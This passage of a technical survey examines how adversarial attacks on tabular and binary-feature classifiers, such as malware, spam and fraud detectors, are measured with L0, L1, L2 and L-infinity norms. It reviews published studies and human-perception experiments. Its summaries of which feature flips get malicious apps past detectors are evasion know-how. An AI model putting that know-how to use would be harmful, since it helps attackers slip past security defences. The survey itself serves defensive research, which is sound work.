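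Even when an attacker knows which flips are best, the number needed depends on the classifier. *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (2020) proves that some linear classifiers are hard to fool. One of them withstands an average of √d/8 flips on a random image of d black-or-white pixels, or 3.5 flips for 784 pixels. The classifiers in the paper's experiments were much easier to fool.

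### Nonlinear models

In a nonlinear model, the value of one flip can depend on another. Suppose a fraud detector adds 3 to a payment's safety score if the device and the delivery address are both familiar, and adds 1 if the card is domestic. A payment starts with all three flags at 0. Flipping only the device flag or only the address flag gains nothing, so the card flag has the largest single gain. An attacker who picks the best flip at each step therefore starts with the card and raises the score by only 1 after two flips, whereas flipping the device and address flags would raise it by 3.

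In general, the only way to be sure of finding the best combination of flags to change is to search for it, and the number of combinations grows very quickly. The 22,761 flags of Al-Dujaili and colleagues form about 259 million pairs and 2 trillion triples. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) notes that finding a change with the smallest L0 is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. L1 doesn't remove this difficulty for flags, because the smallest L1 change is also the smallest L0 change.

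Attackers therefore use the gradient as a rough guide. The L1 step, which puts the whole budget on one feature, becomes an attack that flips one binary feature at a time. *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware* (2020) describes a version that changes the 0 with the largest gradient to a 1. How well this works can depend on which gradient is used. In the experiment by Al-Dujaili and colleagues, the version that used the gradient of the model's loss got 42% of malicious programs past an undefended detector. An earlier attack by Grosse and colleagues, which used the gradient of the output for the harmless class, got 99.7% past the same detector.

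Jafari and Shameli-Sendi tested how much rounding weakens attacks on nonlinear models, using 3,104 malicious Android apps, each described by 10,000 flags. Their own rounding method sorts the flags by the size of the fractional change, then flips them one at a time until the detector classifies the app as harmless. The table compares this method with the better of the two usual methods, for one attack that minimises L2 and another that minimises an approximation of L0.

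| Detector | L2 attack, usual rounding | L2 attack, new rounding | L0 attack, usual rounding | L0 attack, new rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 49% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Trained on rounded sign-step attacks | 26% | 68% | 79% | 86% |
| Trained on a mixture of attacks | 37% | 65% | 81% | 93% |
| Trained on attacks, with a second model to detect them | 8% | 37% | 70% | 80% |

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi explain that the L2 attack makes many small fractional changes, which are hard to turn into flips. The norm is only part of the reason, because the L2 attack also stops close to the point where the detector's classification changes, so rounding can easily change it back. L1 may be a natural way to count flips, but it isn't always the best norm for finding them. Another attack that took L2 steps but went further succeeded on 80–92% of apps against the three defended detectors, while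 its L1 counterpart succeeded on 33% against the detector trained on a mixture of attacks.

### The attacker's effort

Another argument for L1 is based on the attacker's effort. In *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020) recommend L1 if the attacker finds it easier to change a few features a lot than to change most of them slightly, and L2 otherwise. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017) similarly associates L1 with effort that depends on the number of modified features.

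This reasoning helps to choose between L1 and L2 for continuous features, which an attacker can change by a little or a lot, but not for binary features, which can only switch between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues tested their method on spam filters with up to 500 binary features, each recording whether an e-mail contained a certain word, and let the attacker modify up to 20 words. An L2 budget of √20, or about 4.47, would have allowed exactly the same e-mails.

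The effort argument does give the count a useful meaning. In the spam example, an L1 distance of 5 means five modified words, and a defender can measure security as the average number of words a spammer has to modify. A filter that relies on a few words scores poorly on this measure. To lower the score by 10, a spammer has to modify only one word if its weight is 10, but ten words if every weight is 1. Zhang and colleagues found that choosing features with this measure in mind made the filter more secure, with similar accuracy in the absence of an attack.

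### What a count leaves out

L1 counts every flip equally, though flips can have very different meanings. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) considers a program that calls a Windows function to write to a file. An attacker could replace this call with one that reads a file, or with one that writes to the system registry. The first replacement keeps the medium and changes the operation, while the second does roughly the reverse. It isn't obvious which change is smaller, but both have the same size under L1.

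The direction of a flip can matter even more. Malware authors can usually add a harmless function call without breaking their program, but removing a call may disable the attack. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) notes that attackers can modify almost any feature taken from a program's file by adding useless content to the file. Podschwadt and Takabi accept that an attacker might find another way to write the same malicious behaviour, but they expect this to take a lot of effort. No norm can distinguish additions from removals, since δ and −δ always have the same size, so the threat model has to specify the permitted directions separately.

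In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) cite a survey in which nine out of ten studies of attacks on PDF malware detectors assumed an attacker who could only add features. They think this attacker deserves attention because adding features takes little effort and already works. Their defence forbids negative weights, so adding a feature can never make a file look less malicious. It cut successful evasions to almost zero for malware and to zero for spam, though they warn that such models usually lose some accuracy.

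However, the direction in which an attacker can change features depends on the domain. Spammers can add innocent words, but they can also remove a suspicious word by misspelling it, as in "che4p". The guarantee from non-negative weights no longer holds against a spammer who does this.

Flips also differ in how much they make a record stand out, even though each has an L1 size of 1. In a set of 100,000 payments, setting a flag that half of them have puts the altered payment among 50,000 others. Setting a flag that one payment in 10,000 has puts it among ten others, few enough for someone to check by hand.

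Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's results show that even a very small number of flips can be easy for a machine to detect. When their attack ignored the second model in the strongest defence, it typically needed only two flips to fool the main detector, but the second model flagged 97% of the altered apps. A different second model flagged only 2% of the apps altered by the attack, which typically had four flips.

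Finally, the L1 size measures how much the record has changed, which may have little to do with how much work the attacker did. One change to a program can flip several flags. The Android data that Podschwadt and Takabi used has separate flags for restricted function calls, the permissions an app requests and the permissions it uses. Adding one call to a protected function could set a flag of each type, for an L1 size of 3, while rewriting a large part of the program to remove one call might have an L1 size of only 1.

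A single action by an attacker can also change binary and numeric features together. In the malware data of Simonetto and colleagues, the number of import flags set to 1 must stay below the total number of imports, which is a separate feature. An attacker who sets one more flag may therefore have to raise the total too. If the total ranges from 0 to 1,000 and the analyst uses min-max scaling, raising it by one adds 0.001 to the L1 size of the change, while setting the flag adds 1.

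## How does L2 weigh a flipped flag against a changed number?

An L2 budget covers flags and numbers together, so every flip leaves less room for changes to the numbers. The size of the reduction depends on the definition of the norm and on how the analyst stored and scaled the data, not on what the flag means.

### The share of the budget that a flip uses

Write δ_num for the part of δ that belongs to the continuous features. Each flipped flag adds 1² = 1 to the squared L2 size, so if k flags flip,

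‖δ‖₂² = ‖δ_num‖₂² + k.

Under a budget of ε, the L2 size of the change to the continuous features can therefore be at most √(ε² − k), and k can't exceed ε². The payment record has 16 continuous features, so an attacker who moves them all by the same amount can move each by at most √(ε² − k)/4. The table gives this limit for five budgets, as a share of each feature's range.

| Budget ε | No flips | One flip | Two flips | Three flips |
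|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | not allowed | not allowed | not allowed |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | not allowed | not allowed |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.166 | not allowed | not allowed |
| 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.280 | 0.125 | not allowed |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.433 | 0.354 | 0.25 |

With ε at 0.5, the attacker can change every number by an eighth of its range. If payments run from 0 to 10,000 euros, the attacker could instead change the amount alone by 5,000 euros. The attacker could not flip the flag for a new device. With ε at 1, a single flip is possible but leaves no room for any other change.

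A flip thus has the same L2 size as moving one number across its entire range, or moving all 16 by a quarter of theirs. In a dataset with 400 continuous features, it equals moving each of them by 0.05. These equivalences result from storing flags as 0 and 1 and scaling numbers to the same interval, not from considering what a fraudster can do or what a bank would consider small.

The budget also affects whether a flip is worth making. Suppose the model is a weighted sum, g holds the weights of the continuous features, and flipping a certain flag adds w to the score. Moving only the numbers gains ε‖g‖₂, while flipping the flag first gains w + √(ε² − 1)‖g‖₂. The flip is the better choice when

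w > (ε − √(ε² − 1)) ‖g‖₂.

If all 16 weights are 0.5, then ‖g‖₂ = 2. The flip has to add more than 2 to be worthwhile at ε = 1, but only 1.07 at ε = 1.2 and 0.54 at ε = 2. If flipping the flag adds 1.5, an attacker would leave it alone at ε = 1 and flip it at ε = 1.2. Robustness at one budget may therefore be a poor guide to which features are exposed at a slightly larger one.

In 2021, Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues chose an L2 budget of 0.2 for loan records, which is too small to flip any flag stored as 0 or 1. Their budget of 4 for network records is large enough for 16 flips.

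### One fact, several encodings

The equation applies when each flag occupies one column. Changing a one-hot category alters two columns, so it adds 2 to the squared size instead of 1. Other encodings of the same information give other sizes.

| Change | How the analyst stores it | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to no | One 0/1 column | 1 | 1 |
| Yes to no | Two one-hot columns | 2 | 1.41 |
| One category to another | One-hot columns | 2 | 1.41 |
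| To or from the reference category | One-hot columns without one for the reference category | 1 | 1 |
| One of five categories to another | Codes 0 to 4, min-max scaled | 0.25 to 1 | 0.25 to 1 |

Statisticians often leave out one of the one-hot columns, because the others determine its value. A record with zeros in all the remaining columns then belongs to the omitted category, called the reference. If "grocery" is the reference, changing a grocery payment to a travel payment has an L2 size of 1, while changing a travel payment to an electronics payment has an L2 size of 1.41. The choice of reference is usually arbitrary, but with ε at 1.2 it would determine which of these changes an attacker can make.

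Numeric codes are as misleading under L2 as under L-infinity. If merchant types are numbered alphabetically, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can change the type to one up to two places away in the list, but the same budget is too small to change the type at all if the analyst uses one-hot columns.

*Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* treats the size of a one-hot change as a basic fault of L2 for tables. Changing a category always produces a large, fixed distance, whereas much smaller changes to numbers can fool the same model. An attack must therefore either severely restrict category changes or permit disproportionately large perturbations. In the payment record, for example, the smallest budget that allows any one-hot change, 1.41, also lets all 16 numbers move at once by 35% of their range. The paper's own attack instead measures distance in a learned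 representation of the data.

### Scaling and the price of a flip

Standardisation changes the size of a flip again, and by a different factor for each flag. If a share q of the records have a 1, the flag's standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)). Dividing by it gives a flip a size of

1 / √(q(1 − q)).

If each feature is divided by its standard deviation, flipping a flag changes the record by an L2 distance of 2 when the flag is 1 in half the records, and about 10 when it is 1 in 1% of them. Flipping a flag that only one payment in 10,000 has would need an L2 budget of about 100.

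The next table converts these sizes to euros, which are easier to judge. It shows the change in payment amount that has the same L2 size as one flip, for payments that range from 0 to 10,000 euros with a standard deviation of 400 euros.

| Treatment of the data | Size of one flip | Equivalent change in the amount |
|---|---|---|
| Amount standardised, flag left at 0 and 1 | 1 | 400 euros |
| Both standardised, flag is 1 in 50% of records | 2 | 800 euros |
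| Both standardised, flag is 1 in 10% of records | 3.33 | 1,333 euros |
| Both standardised, flag is 1 in 1% of records | 10.05 | 4,020 euros |
| Amount min-max scaled, flag multiplied by 0.3 | 0.3 | 3,000 euros |
| Amount min-max scaled, flag left at 0 and 1 | 1 | 10,000 euros |

The equivalent amount varies by a factor of 25, though the payment and the flag are the same throughout.

Norms ignore direction, so removing a rare flag uses as much of the budget as adding one. Arguably, adding a rare flag should count as a large change because it makes a payment stand out, but removing one makes the payment look more ordinary. The size of a flip also depends on which records the analyst keeps. If a flag equals 1 in 1% of all payments but in 20% of a training set that contains extra fraud cases, standardising on that training set cuts the size of a flip from 10 to 2.5.

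An analyst can also set the price deliberately by multiplying the flag columns by a constant c, so that

‖δ‖₂² = ‖δ_num‖₂² + c²k.

With c = 0.3 and min-max scaled numbers, a budget of 0.5 allows two flips, which together have a size of 0.42. Each of the 16 numbers can still move by 0.066. A third flip would bring the size to 0.52, which is over the budget. Multiplying the flags by 0.3 needn't change a linear model's predictions, because dividing its weights on the flags by 0.3 gives every record the same score as before. The model would still appear less robust at the same ε. Stating the multiplier is nevertheless better than letting a preprocessing default set the size of a flip, because a fraud analyst can dispute a stated value.

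### A parallel from regression

Statisticians have a related problem in regressions that penalise large coefficients. The lasso penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients, and ridge regression the sum of their squares. Both penalties depend on units, because a feature measured in larger units needs a larger coefficient to have the same effect. In *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, Larsson and Wallin (2025) studied how this dependence affects binary features. Their results concern a limit on a model's coefficients, so they are a parallel to the attack problem and not evidence about attacks.

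For uncorrelated features and data without noise, their formula for the lasso is simple. If a flag stays at 0 and 1 and has a true positive coefficient β, the estimate is

β − λ / (n q(1 − q)), or zero if that is negative,

where n is the number of records and λ the strength of the penalty. Take β = 1, n = 1,000 and λ = 50. A flag that is 1 in half the records gets an estimate of 0.8, one that is 1 in 10% gets 0.44, and one that is 1 in 1% gets zero. All three have the same true effect. The factor 1/(q(1 − q)) is the square of the size of a standardised flip.

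Larsson and Wallin found the same pattern in a noisy simulation with 500 records and 1,000 features, 20 of which had a real effect. When they left the flags unscaled, the estimate for a flag with 99% ones was consistently zero. Scaling also changed the results on real data, a set of chemical measurements called triazines. The five features with the largest lasso coefficients after standardisation all had coefficients of zero when Larsson and Wallin instead divided each feature by its largest absolute value.

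Their remedy is to divide each flag by its variance for the lasso and by its standard deviation for ridge regression. This removes the influence of q but makes the estimates more variable. The remedy doesn't carry over to attacks, because standardising the flags makes the L2 size of a flip depend on q.

An L2 budget also needs a stated exchange rate between flips and numeric changes. Larsson and Wallin write κ for the number of standard deviations of a continuous feature that should count as much as one flip. They use κ = 2, following an argument by the statistician Andrew Gelman, but stress that knowledge of the data should decide it where possible. They also show that, in the lasso, standardising the numbers but leaving the flags unscaled implicitly sets κ to 4 for a flag that is 1 in half the records. In an L2 budget, the same scaling makes a flip count as one standard deviation. Storing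 the flags as 0 and 2 instead of 0 and 1 makes every flip count as two.

### The reasons researchers give

*Generating Practical Adversarial Network Traffic Flows Using NIDSGAN* gives two reasons for bounding its attack in L2: a very large change to a feature can make a traffic record invalid or stop the attack from working, and perturbations with a large L2 size are generally easier for statistical detectors to notice. The paper objects to L-infinity because it lets every feature change by the full ε, and to L0 because it lets a few features change by any amount, which may create an obvious outlier. An L0 attack that changes fewer than five features may also replace the ones that define the malicious traffic with harmless behaviour.

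The point about outliers is sound, but the case against L-infinity is weaker. With ε at 0.3, as in the paper, both L2 and L-infinity cap the change to any single feature at 0.3, so neither norm is better at preventing very large changes. L2 also limits how many features can approach the cap, but so would a smaller L-infinity budget. With 123 columns, an L-infinity budget of 0.027 would keep every perturbation within an L2 distance of 0.3. The paper compares the norms at the same ε, which makes L-infinity look looser than it has to be.

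It is also unrealistic to let the paper's L-infinity attacker move every column, because the attack never changes one-hot columns. One-hot encoding turns the original 41 features into 123 columns, so at least 83 columns stay fixed. Moving the other 40 by 0.3 each would give an L2 distance of about 1.9, compared with 3.3 for moving all 123.

Because the categories are fixed, the experiment can't show whether L2 weighs a category change sensibly. It does show that a numeric attack may need far less L2 distance than the 1.41 that a one-hot change requires. Against detectors whose training data the attacker could see, the attack succeeded almost every time at a distance of 0.1 on one dataset and 0.275 on the other.

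Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, call L2 "suitable for both numerical and categorical features" and set ε to 0.5 on all four of their datasets. L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity can all be calculated for both types. Whether L2 is suitable depends on how much distance a category change adds, and if the categories are unscaled one-hot columns, a budget of 0.5 rules out every such change. Using the same budget for every dataset also restricts each feature more when there are more features. If all the features move equally, 0.5 allows a shift of 0.063 in each of the 63 features of their phishing data, but would allow only 0.018 in a dataset with 756.

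Simonetto and colleagues also give the more modest reason that L2 is the most established norm and that nobody had checked the alternatives against human judgement. That is a fair reason to use L2 when comparing results with earlier papers, but it doesn't show that a change of 0.5 is small for a loan application.

The best argument for L2 on mixed records may be that a single budget lets an attacker trade flips against changes to numbers, as a fraudster with limited time or money might. None of these papers makes this argument. The fraudster's rate of trade would depend on the cost of a stolen card or a new device, so an L2 budget represents that trade only if someone has scaled the features to match those costs.

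### Robustness to one norm at the expense of another

The choice of norm also matters for defence, because making a model robust under one norm can make it less robust under another. For example, one linear model might have weights (1, 0, 0, 0) and another (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). An L-infinity attacker with budget ε can shift the first model's score by ε and the second's by 2ε. An L1 attacker with the same budget can shift the first by ε but the second by only 0.5ε. Spreading the weights therefore helps against L1 and hurts against L-infinity. An L2 attacker can shift either score by ε.

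Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that on a certain artificial dataset no classifier of any kind can escape this conflict. Each record has a label y, which is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and two sorts of feature:

- one strong feature, x₀, which equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise
- d weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

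The dataset resembles a mixed record in which x₀ is a flag stored as −1 or 1 and the weak features are standardised numbers. Let p₀ = 0.95, α = 2 and d = 10,000, so that η = 0.02. A classifier that uses only the flag is 95% accurate, and one that adds up the numbers is about 98% accurate. An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.04 can't flip the flag, but can shift every number by 2η, which makes the numbers look exactly like those of the opposite class. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the flag, but would need a budget of about 200 to bring a typical sum of the numbers down to zero.

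The proof uses one attack of each kind. When the L-infinity attacker reverses the numbers in a record labelled +1, the result has a flag typical of +1 and numbers typical of −1. When the L1 attacker reverses the flag in a record labelled −1, the result has the same combination. The classifier can't distinguish the two records, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. Its accuracies under the two attacks therefore add up to exactly 100%, and their average is 50%, the same as random guessing.

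The theorem extends to other pairs of dual norms but not to L2, which is its own dual. In this dataset, flipping the flag has an L2 size of 2, and reversing all the numbers has an L2 size of 2α, or 4 in the example. Neither size depends on the number of features. If the flag can take only its two valid values, the accuracy of the classifier that uses it stays at 95% for any L2 budget ε below 2, then drops to zero at 2. The accuracy of the classifier that adds up the numbers declines gradually, to 54% at a budget of 1.9 and 50% at 2. Raising ε from just below 2 to 2 therefore reverses which classifier looks more robust.

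This suggests a risk for adversarial training on mixed records. If the L2 budget for training attacks is too small to flip a flag, the attacks never alter one, and the model may learn to rely on flags more heavily. Tramèr and Boneh experimented only with images, so they did not test this.

Their proof depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that the weak features are independent once the label is known, that they are all equally informative, and that each becomes less informative as their number grows. It also assumes that the budgets are just large enough to reverse each group of features. Tramèr and Boneh caution that real data is much more complicated, and that results on such simple distributions need not mean that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They also describe settings where a nonlinear model can resist both L1 and L-infinity attacks.

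Their experiments on handwritten digits provide some practical evidence of the conflict. They trained networks against attacks in one norm or in all three, with budgets of 0.3 for L-infinity, 10 for L1 and 2 for L2. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 test pictures. In the last column, the attacker picks whichever norm works best on each picture.

| Trained against | L-infinity attacks | L1 attacks | L2 attacks | Any of the three |
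|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 0% |
| L-infinity | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| L1 | 0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0% |
| L2 | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| The strongest of the three for each picture | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

The L2-trained network fails against L-infinity attacks partly because they can exceed the L2 limit used in its training. On a 784-pixel picture, an L-infinity change of 0.3 can have an L2 size of 8.4, over four times that limit. The last row is better evidence of a conflict between norms, because that network trained against every attack and still did worse in each norm than the network trained on that norm alone. Without any conflict, one network could have reached 71.8% in the last column.

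However, Tramèr and Boneh attribute part of the shortfall to the training method. Most pixels in these pictures are close to 0 or 1, and the network trained against L-infinity learned to ignore changes below about 0.3, which also left attacks with no gradient to follow. Under L1, a gradient-based attack left the network with 67% accuracy, but an attack that doesn't use gradients cut it to 15%. A network trained on gradient-based attacks in all three norms can therefore seem to resist L1 and L2 attacks when it doesn't. On small colour photographs, where they tested L-infinity and L1, the shortfall was smaller. The best joint network reached 61.1% accuracy, compared with a possible 66.2%.

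The same concern was one reason Scionis and colleagues gave in 2026 for not relying on a single norm.

An attacker may be able to change both the numbers and the flag in a mixed record. In the artificial dataset, reversing the numbers and flipping the flag turns each record into a typical member of the opposite class, so a classifier's accuracy falls from 98% to 2%. Tramèr and Boneh tested a weaker combination, in which the attacker splits one budget between L-infinity and L1. It lowered the joint network's accuracy on the photographs only from 61.1% to 58.0%. That result doesn't apply to an attacker with separate full budgets for the numbers and the flags.

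## Does a small norm make a change hard for an analyst to notice?

No experiment seems to have tested whether a small norm makes a change to a tabular record hard for an analyst to notice. Researchers first adopted norms for images, and experiments with images show that people can notice changes with a small norm and miss changes with a large one. Studies of tabular data have used formulas instead of human readers to estimate how noticeable a change is, and several of those formulas are norms.

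### Three questions about an altered record

"Hard to notice" can mean different things, so it helps to ask three separate questions:

1. Can a person who sees both records tell them apart?
2. Does the altered record look odd to someone who has not seen the original?
3. Is the original label still correct for the altered record?

A change is imperceptible if the answer to the first question is no, and the altered record is plausible if the answer to the second is no. The answer to the third determines whether the attack worked, because a model that gives the altered record a different label hasn't made a mistake if the record deserves that label.

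The eye misses faint changes in pictures, but someone comparing two versions of a table can nearly always see that they differ. Anyone can tell 100 from 101, and a spreadsheet can highlight every changed field. The exceptions are changes too small to display, such as 0.004 euros on a screen that rounds to cents.

The next table applies the three questions to invented changes. Their sizes assume min-max scaling, with payments ranging from 0 to 10,000 euros, ages from 18 to 98, and one-hot columns for employment status.

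| Change | L-infinity size | Visible side by side? | Odd alone? | Original label still correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A payment of 100 euros becomes 101 | 0.0001 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Age 46 becomes 44, but the age group stays "over 45" | 0.025 | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| A payment of 500 euros becomes 5,500, from a company that often pays such sums | 0.5 | Yes | No | Probably |
| "Employed" becomes "unemployed" on a loan application | 1 | Yes | No | Perhaps not |

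Only one of the changes looks odd on its own, and it is one of the smallest. An analyst would spot it by comparing two fields, and no norm of δ includes that comparison.

An analyst usually sees only the altered record. A fraudster submits one version of a payment, so the bank has no original to compare it with. The analyst reads a few fields closely and checks whether they fit together, for example whether a 19-year-old could have held an account for 25 years.

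The more fields an attack changes, the more likely an analyst is to read one of them. Suppose an analyst picks five of a payment's 25 fields at random. The chance that at least one of the five has changed is 20% if the attack altered one field, 50% if it altered three and 99.8% if it altered 16. Moving all 16 numbers in the payment record by 0.05 gave the smallest L2 size of the four changes considered at the start, but it is the change an analyst is most likely to come across. Real analysts don't choose fields at random, though, and they may read a changed field without suspecting it.

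### What people see in altered pictures

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) recruited 399 people in the United States to label pictures online. Each participant chose one of ten labels for each of 25 pictures and rated their confidence from one to five. One group saw unaltered pictures, a second saw pictures altered to fool a neural network, and a third saw pictures altered by a similar amount to fool both the network and people. No participant saw two versions of the same picture.

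| Norm | Pictures | Size of the change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Handwritten digits | 4–5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 | Small colour photographs | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity | Small colour photographs | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The percentages are the participants' average accuracy. Random guessing would get 10% right, so 3% means people consistently read the altered digits as different digits. They were also confident, with an average rating of 4.19.

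A member of the research team made those digits by hand in a photo editor, changing as few pixels as possible. On average, 4.48% of the pixels changed, or about 35 of 784. Goodfellow gives a related example of a 3 and a 7 from the same collection that differ in only 63 pixels. Changing a few pixels is enough to add or remove a stroke, and L0 counts changed pixels regardless of where they are.

For the photographs, the researchers estimated how alike two images look with a formula called structural similarity. They kept the norm fixed and steered one set of attacks toward high similarity and the other toward low similarity, so the gap between the last two columns comes from changes of equal size under the norm.

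This experiment mainly tests the third question, whether the label still holds. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that labelling is only a proxy for similarity, since a person might notice an alteration and still name the object correctly. They also say that smaller budgets might be safe, although attacks might then fail. That caveat matters most for L-infinity, where a budget of 0.1 is about 25 steps on the 0 to 255 brightness scale, while many image studies allow only 8.

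The results show which changes are possible within a budget, and these can be much worse than the changes a typical attack makes. When the attack targeted only the network, people labelled the digits as accurately as before and the L2 photographs almost as accurately.

Two pictures can also look alike when the norm of the difference between them is large. Sharif and colleagues cite photographs that other researchers had rotated or shifted slightly. They still looked much the same, but at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values in each had changed, and the L2 distance was at least 15.83. A rough parallel in a payment record might be replacing one supermarket's code with another's, which has an L2 size of 1.41 in one-hot columns but would mean little to most analysts.

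### The point at which people notice

Sen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, tested the first question more directly. Participants started with a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen a change step by step until the picture was just noticeably different from the original. They could go back to the original at any time. Each participant did this for ten patterns of change per photograph. Eight were simple, ranging from one colour value in one pixel to every value in the picture, and two came from adversarial attacks.

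The researchers enrolled 68 people and kept the 42 who passed all four attention checks. Their analysis uses a simple idea. If a norm matched human perception, people would notice every pattern at the same distance from the original. The researchers therefore calculated

mismatch = largest just-noticeable distance / smallest just-noticeable distance,

where the largest and smallest are taken over the ten patterns. A perfect measure would score 1.

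| Measure of distance | Panda | Macaw | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 73,853 | 499,559 | 46,460 |
| L2 | 142.6 | 95.7 | 89.7 |
| L3 (the same formula with p = 3) | 17.8 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| L-infinity | 14 | 14.3 | 14 |
| Structural similarity, subtracted from 1 | 27,913 | 56,933 | 11,786 |
| L2 between a neural network's internal representations | 512 | 683 | 381 |

These figures use the median participant and leave out trials in which participants gave up without noticing anything. Participants gave up in about half the trials where only one colour value changed. A second calculation that kept those trials gave mismatches of at least 5.7 for every measure.

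The very large numbers for L1 come from comparing concentrated changes with spread-out ones. Suppose people notice a change of 60 steps in a single colour value, or of 4 steps in all 268,203 values. The L1 distances are 60 and about 1.07 million, a ratio of nearly 18,000. The ratio is about 35 under L2 and 15 under L-infinity.

Real attacks may vary less than these ten patterns, so the ratios probably exaggerate the error in comparing two similar attacks. Even so, of two patterns that spread across the whole macaw, people typically noticed one, an attack, at an L2 distance of 1,049 and the other, a uniform change, at 4,402.

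A budget can therefore exclude changes that people miss and allow changes that they notice. One of the cat patterns changed a small rectangle in the middle of the picture. A neural network began to call the cat a lynx at 20 steps, but people did not notice the change until 35. A defender who considers only changes of up to 8 steps would miss attacks between 20 and 35 steps, and so would a person looking at the picture. On the panda, people noticed the sign-step attack at only 4 steps, which is within the same budget.

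Sen and colleagues also surveyed 32 papers on attacks against images and found that 27 used pixel norms. A fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that norms match human perception, half used them because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification. The source of the three-part rule for tables also justifies it only as a convention.

### What carries over to tables

The numbers from these image experiments don't apply to account data. A threshold of 35 brightness steps depends on how the eye processes light, and there is no reason to expect a similar one for an account balance. Participants in both experiments also needed no training to recognise a cat or a digit, whereas a fraud analyst relies on knowledge of what customers normally do.

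Spreading a change across every feature may make it harder to notice in a picture, because faint changes to the pixels can blend into the texture. In a table, it may make the change easier to notice, because it alters more fields that an analyst might read and compare with others.

The norms did worst when people had to notice either a strong change in one place or a weak change everywhere. Setting a budget for mixed records requires a similar comparison, between flipping one flag and changing many numbers slightly. If norms fail at this on pixels, which share a scale, researchers shouldn't assume that norms work on records that combine euros, days and flags.

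The third question, whether the original label still applies after the change, is harder to test on tabular data than on images. A person can look at an altered image of a digit and say which digit it shows. But the correct label for a loan application may be whether the borrower eventually repaid, and nobody can observe that for an application that never existed. An expert could only give an opinion about the altered version. Researchers usually copy the original label and assume that it still applies.

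Sen and colleagues point out that their participants could see the original, which a real inspector may not have. Their method therefore suits the first question, which matters least for tables.

### Seven properties of altered records

*Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* is the most detailed attempt to define imperceptibility for tables. It assumes that people notice changes to table entries more readily than changes to pixels, so a distance alone isn't enough to define it. It proposes seven properties, drawn from earlier literature and not from experiments with readers.

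| Property | What it considers | Does checking it require the original? |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | The L1, L2 or L-infinity size of δ | Yes |
| Sparsity | The number of features changed (L0) | Yes |
| Deviation | A distance that allows for correlations between features | Yes |
| Sensitivity | The sum of changes to numbers, each divided by its standard deviation | Yes |
| Immutability | Whether fields such as race or sex have changed | Yes |
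| Feasibility | Whether each value is realistic | No |
| Feature interdependency | Whether related fields agree | No |

The study calculates the first four properties with formulas and judges the other three using domain knowledge and examples. The last column, which is not part of the study, shows that few of the properties match what an analyst can check. Even deviation, which is supposed to show whether a record fits the rest of the data, compares the altered record with its original. An analyst who sees only the altered record can't make that comparison or tell that someone's race has changed. None of the seven properties directly measures whether the label still holds.

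The study tested five attacks on three kinds of model and five datasets. Two attacks, the sign step and its iterative version, had an L-infinity budget of 0.3. The other three, Carlini–Wagner, DeepFool and LowProFool, searched for a small L2 change. DeepFool repeatedly treats the model as linear and steps toward the nearest point where the model's prediction changes. LowProFool, the weighted attack from 2019, works only on numerical features.

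All five attacks changed nearly every numeric feature. On a diabetes dataset with eight numeric features, they changed between 7.4 and 8 on average. On a breast cancer dataset with 30, they changed almost all of them. In the three mixed datasets, they mainly changed numeric features and rarely changed categorical ones. COMPAS, a set of records about criminal defendants in the United States, has 11 features, four of them numeric, and the attacks typically changed about four features.

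DeepFool was the only attack that changed race, sex or marital status. Against a neural network trained on Adult, a set of census records, it changed the person's race in 648 of 6,513 altered records and their marital status in 1,096. According to the study, the other attacks left these attributes unchanged because they could not change one-hot columns at all. For the two attacks with an L-infinity budget of 0.3, the budget alone rules out such a change.

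Two altered COMPAS records show the difference between checking fields one at a time and comparing them with each other. In one, DeepFool changed a defendant's age from 80 to 18, the number of prior offences from 0 to 38 and the length of stay from 0 to 799, but left the age group at "Greater than 45". In the other, it made almost the same changes to an 83-year-old's record but also changed the age group to "Less than 25". According to the study, the match between age and age group in the second record was most likely a coincidence.

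The second record doesn't contradict itself, but an analyst would surely question an 18-year-old with 38 prior offences. These changes are also large under any norm, so a strict budget would have prevented them. It would still allow some contradictions, such as the one created by the change from 46 to 44.

### Patients with altered measurements

The diabetes data shows more clearly what a comparatively small norm allows. The table shows how three attacks changed the record of one patient without diabetes so that a logistic regression model predicted the disease.

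| Version | Glucose | Insulin | Body mass index | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86 | 71 | 30.2 | 24 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 136 | 69.3 | 43.2 | 24.3 |
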